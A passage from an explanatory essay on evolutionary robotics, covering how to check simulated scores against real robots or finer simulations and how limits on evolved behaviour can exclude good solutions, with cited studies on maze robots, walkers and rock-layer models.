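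Simulated creatures that nobody plans to build can't be checked against a real robot. But Mouret and colleagues describe their method more generally as a way to connect a slow, accurate evaluation with a fast, partly accurate one, so a slow simulation could replace the robot. Ten trials with a time step ten times shorter would take as much computation as 100 ordinary trials, or just over 1% of the 8,000 in their experiment. This check would find errors that depend on the time step but miss those that both simulations share.

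Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis want simulators to report how much confidence to place in a score. One way is to repeat a trial many times with small changes in properties such as friction and measure how much the score varies. Another is to use a shared database of simulated behaviours and their results on real robots.

### Rules that exclude good surprises

Strict limits make a simulated world harder to exploit, but they also remove good solutions. Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen, in *Automatic synthesis of controllers for real robots based on preprogrammed behaviors*, measured both effects with a small wheeled robot in a maze. The robot passed two rows of lights that showed which way to turn at the next two junctions. In one version, the evolved network could only choose between preprogrammed behaviours for following a wall, turning left and turning right. In the other, it controlled the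 wheels directly.

After 30 runs of each version, the restricted networks solved the maze in 87% of simulated trials and the unrestricted ones in 42%. The five best restricted networks succeeded in 98% of trials in simulation and 95% on the real robot. The five best unrestricted ones succeeded in 79% in simulation and 81% on the robot, so on average they transferred about as well. Here the restriction mainly made it easier for evolution to find good solutions.

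The restricted robots had to stop and turn on the spot at each junction. Some unrestricted robots cut corners and kept moving as they turned, which sometimes made them faster. The three permitted behaviours ruled this out, although it was a legitimate way to turn.

Rules about how a behaviour should look carry the same risk. To discourage jumping, Boeing stopped a trial if the robot's torso rose well above its starting height, which would also have eliminated a robot that hopped well. Dharna and colleagues describe a move by the Go program AlphaGo that was so unconventional that players thought the operator had made a mistake. A filter for implausible moves would have removed it, but it helped to win the game and is now part of expert play.

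Limits on physics are easier to justify than limits on behaviour. Preventing limbs from turning faster than the engine can accurately simulate excludes only behaviour whose score would have been unreliable anyway. A rule that walkers must stay upright also excludes ways of moving that the engine may simulate accurately. The designer can instead leave such creatures in the population and inspect them afterwards.

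Whoever inspects the evolved results needs to know the subject. Lehman and colleagues describe how Marc Schoenauer evolved models of underground rock layers to match the echoes of controlled explosions. The models scored very well on a standard geological criterion, but an expert rejected them at once because they described chaotic piles of angular rocks, which real rock layers don't resemble. Nobody had thought to make the score penalize such shapes.

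How much of this effort is worthwhile depends on the experiment. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis point out that some studies, including their group's own work on encouraging varied behaviour, don't need accurate physics, so a fast and flexible simulator is enough.
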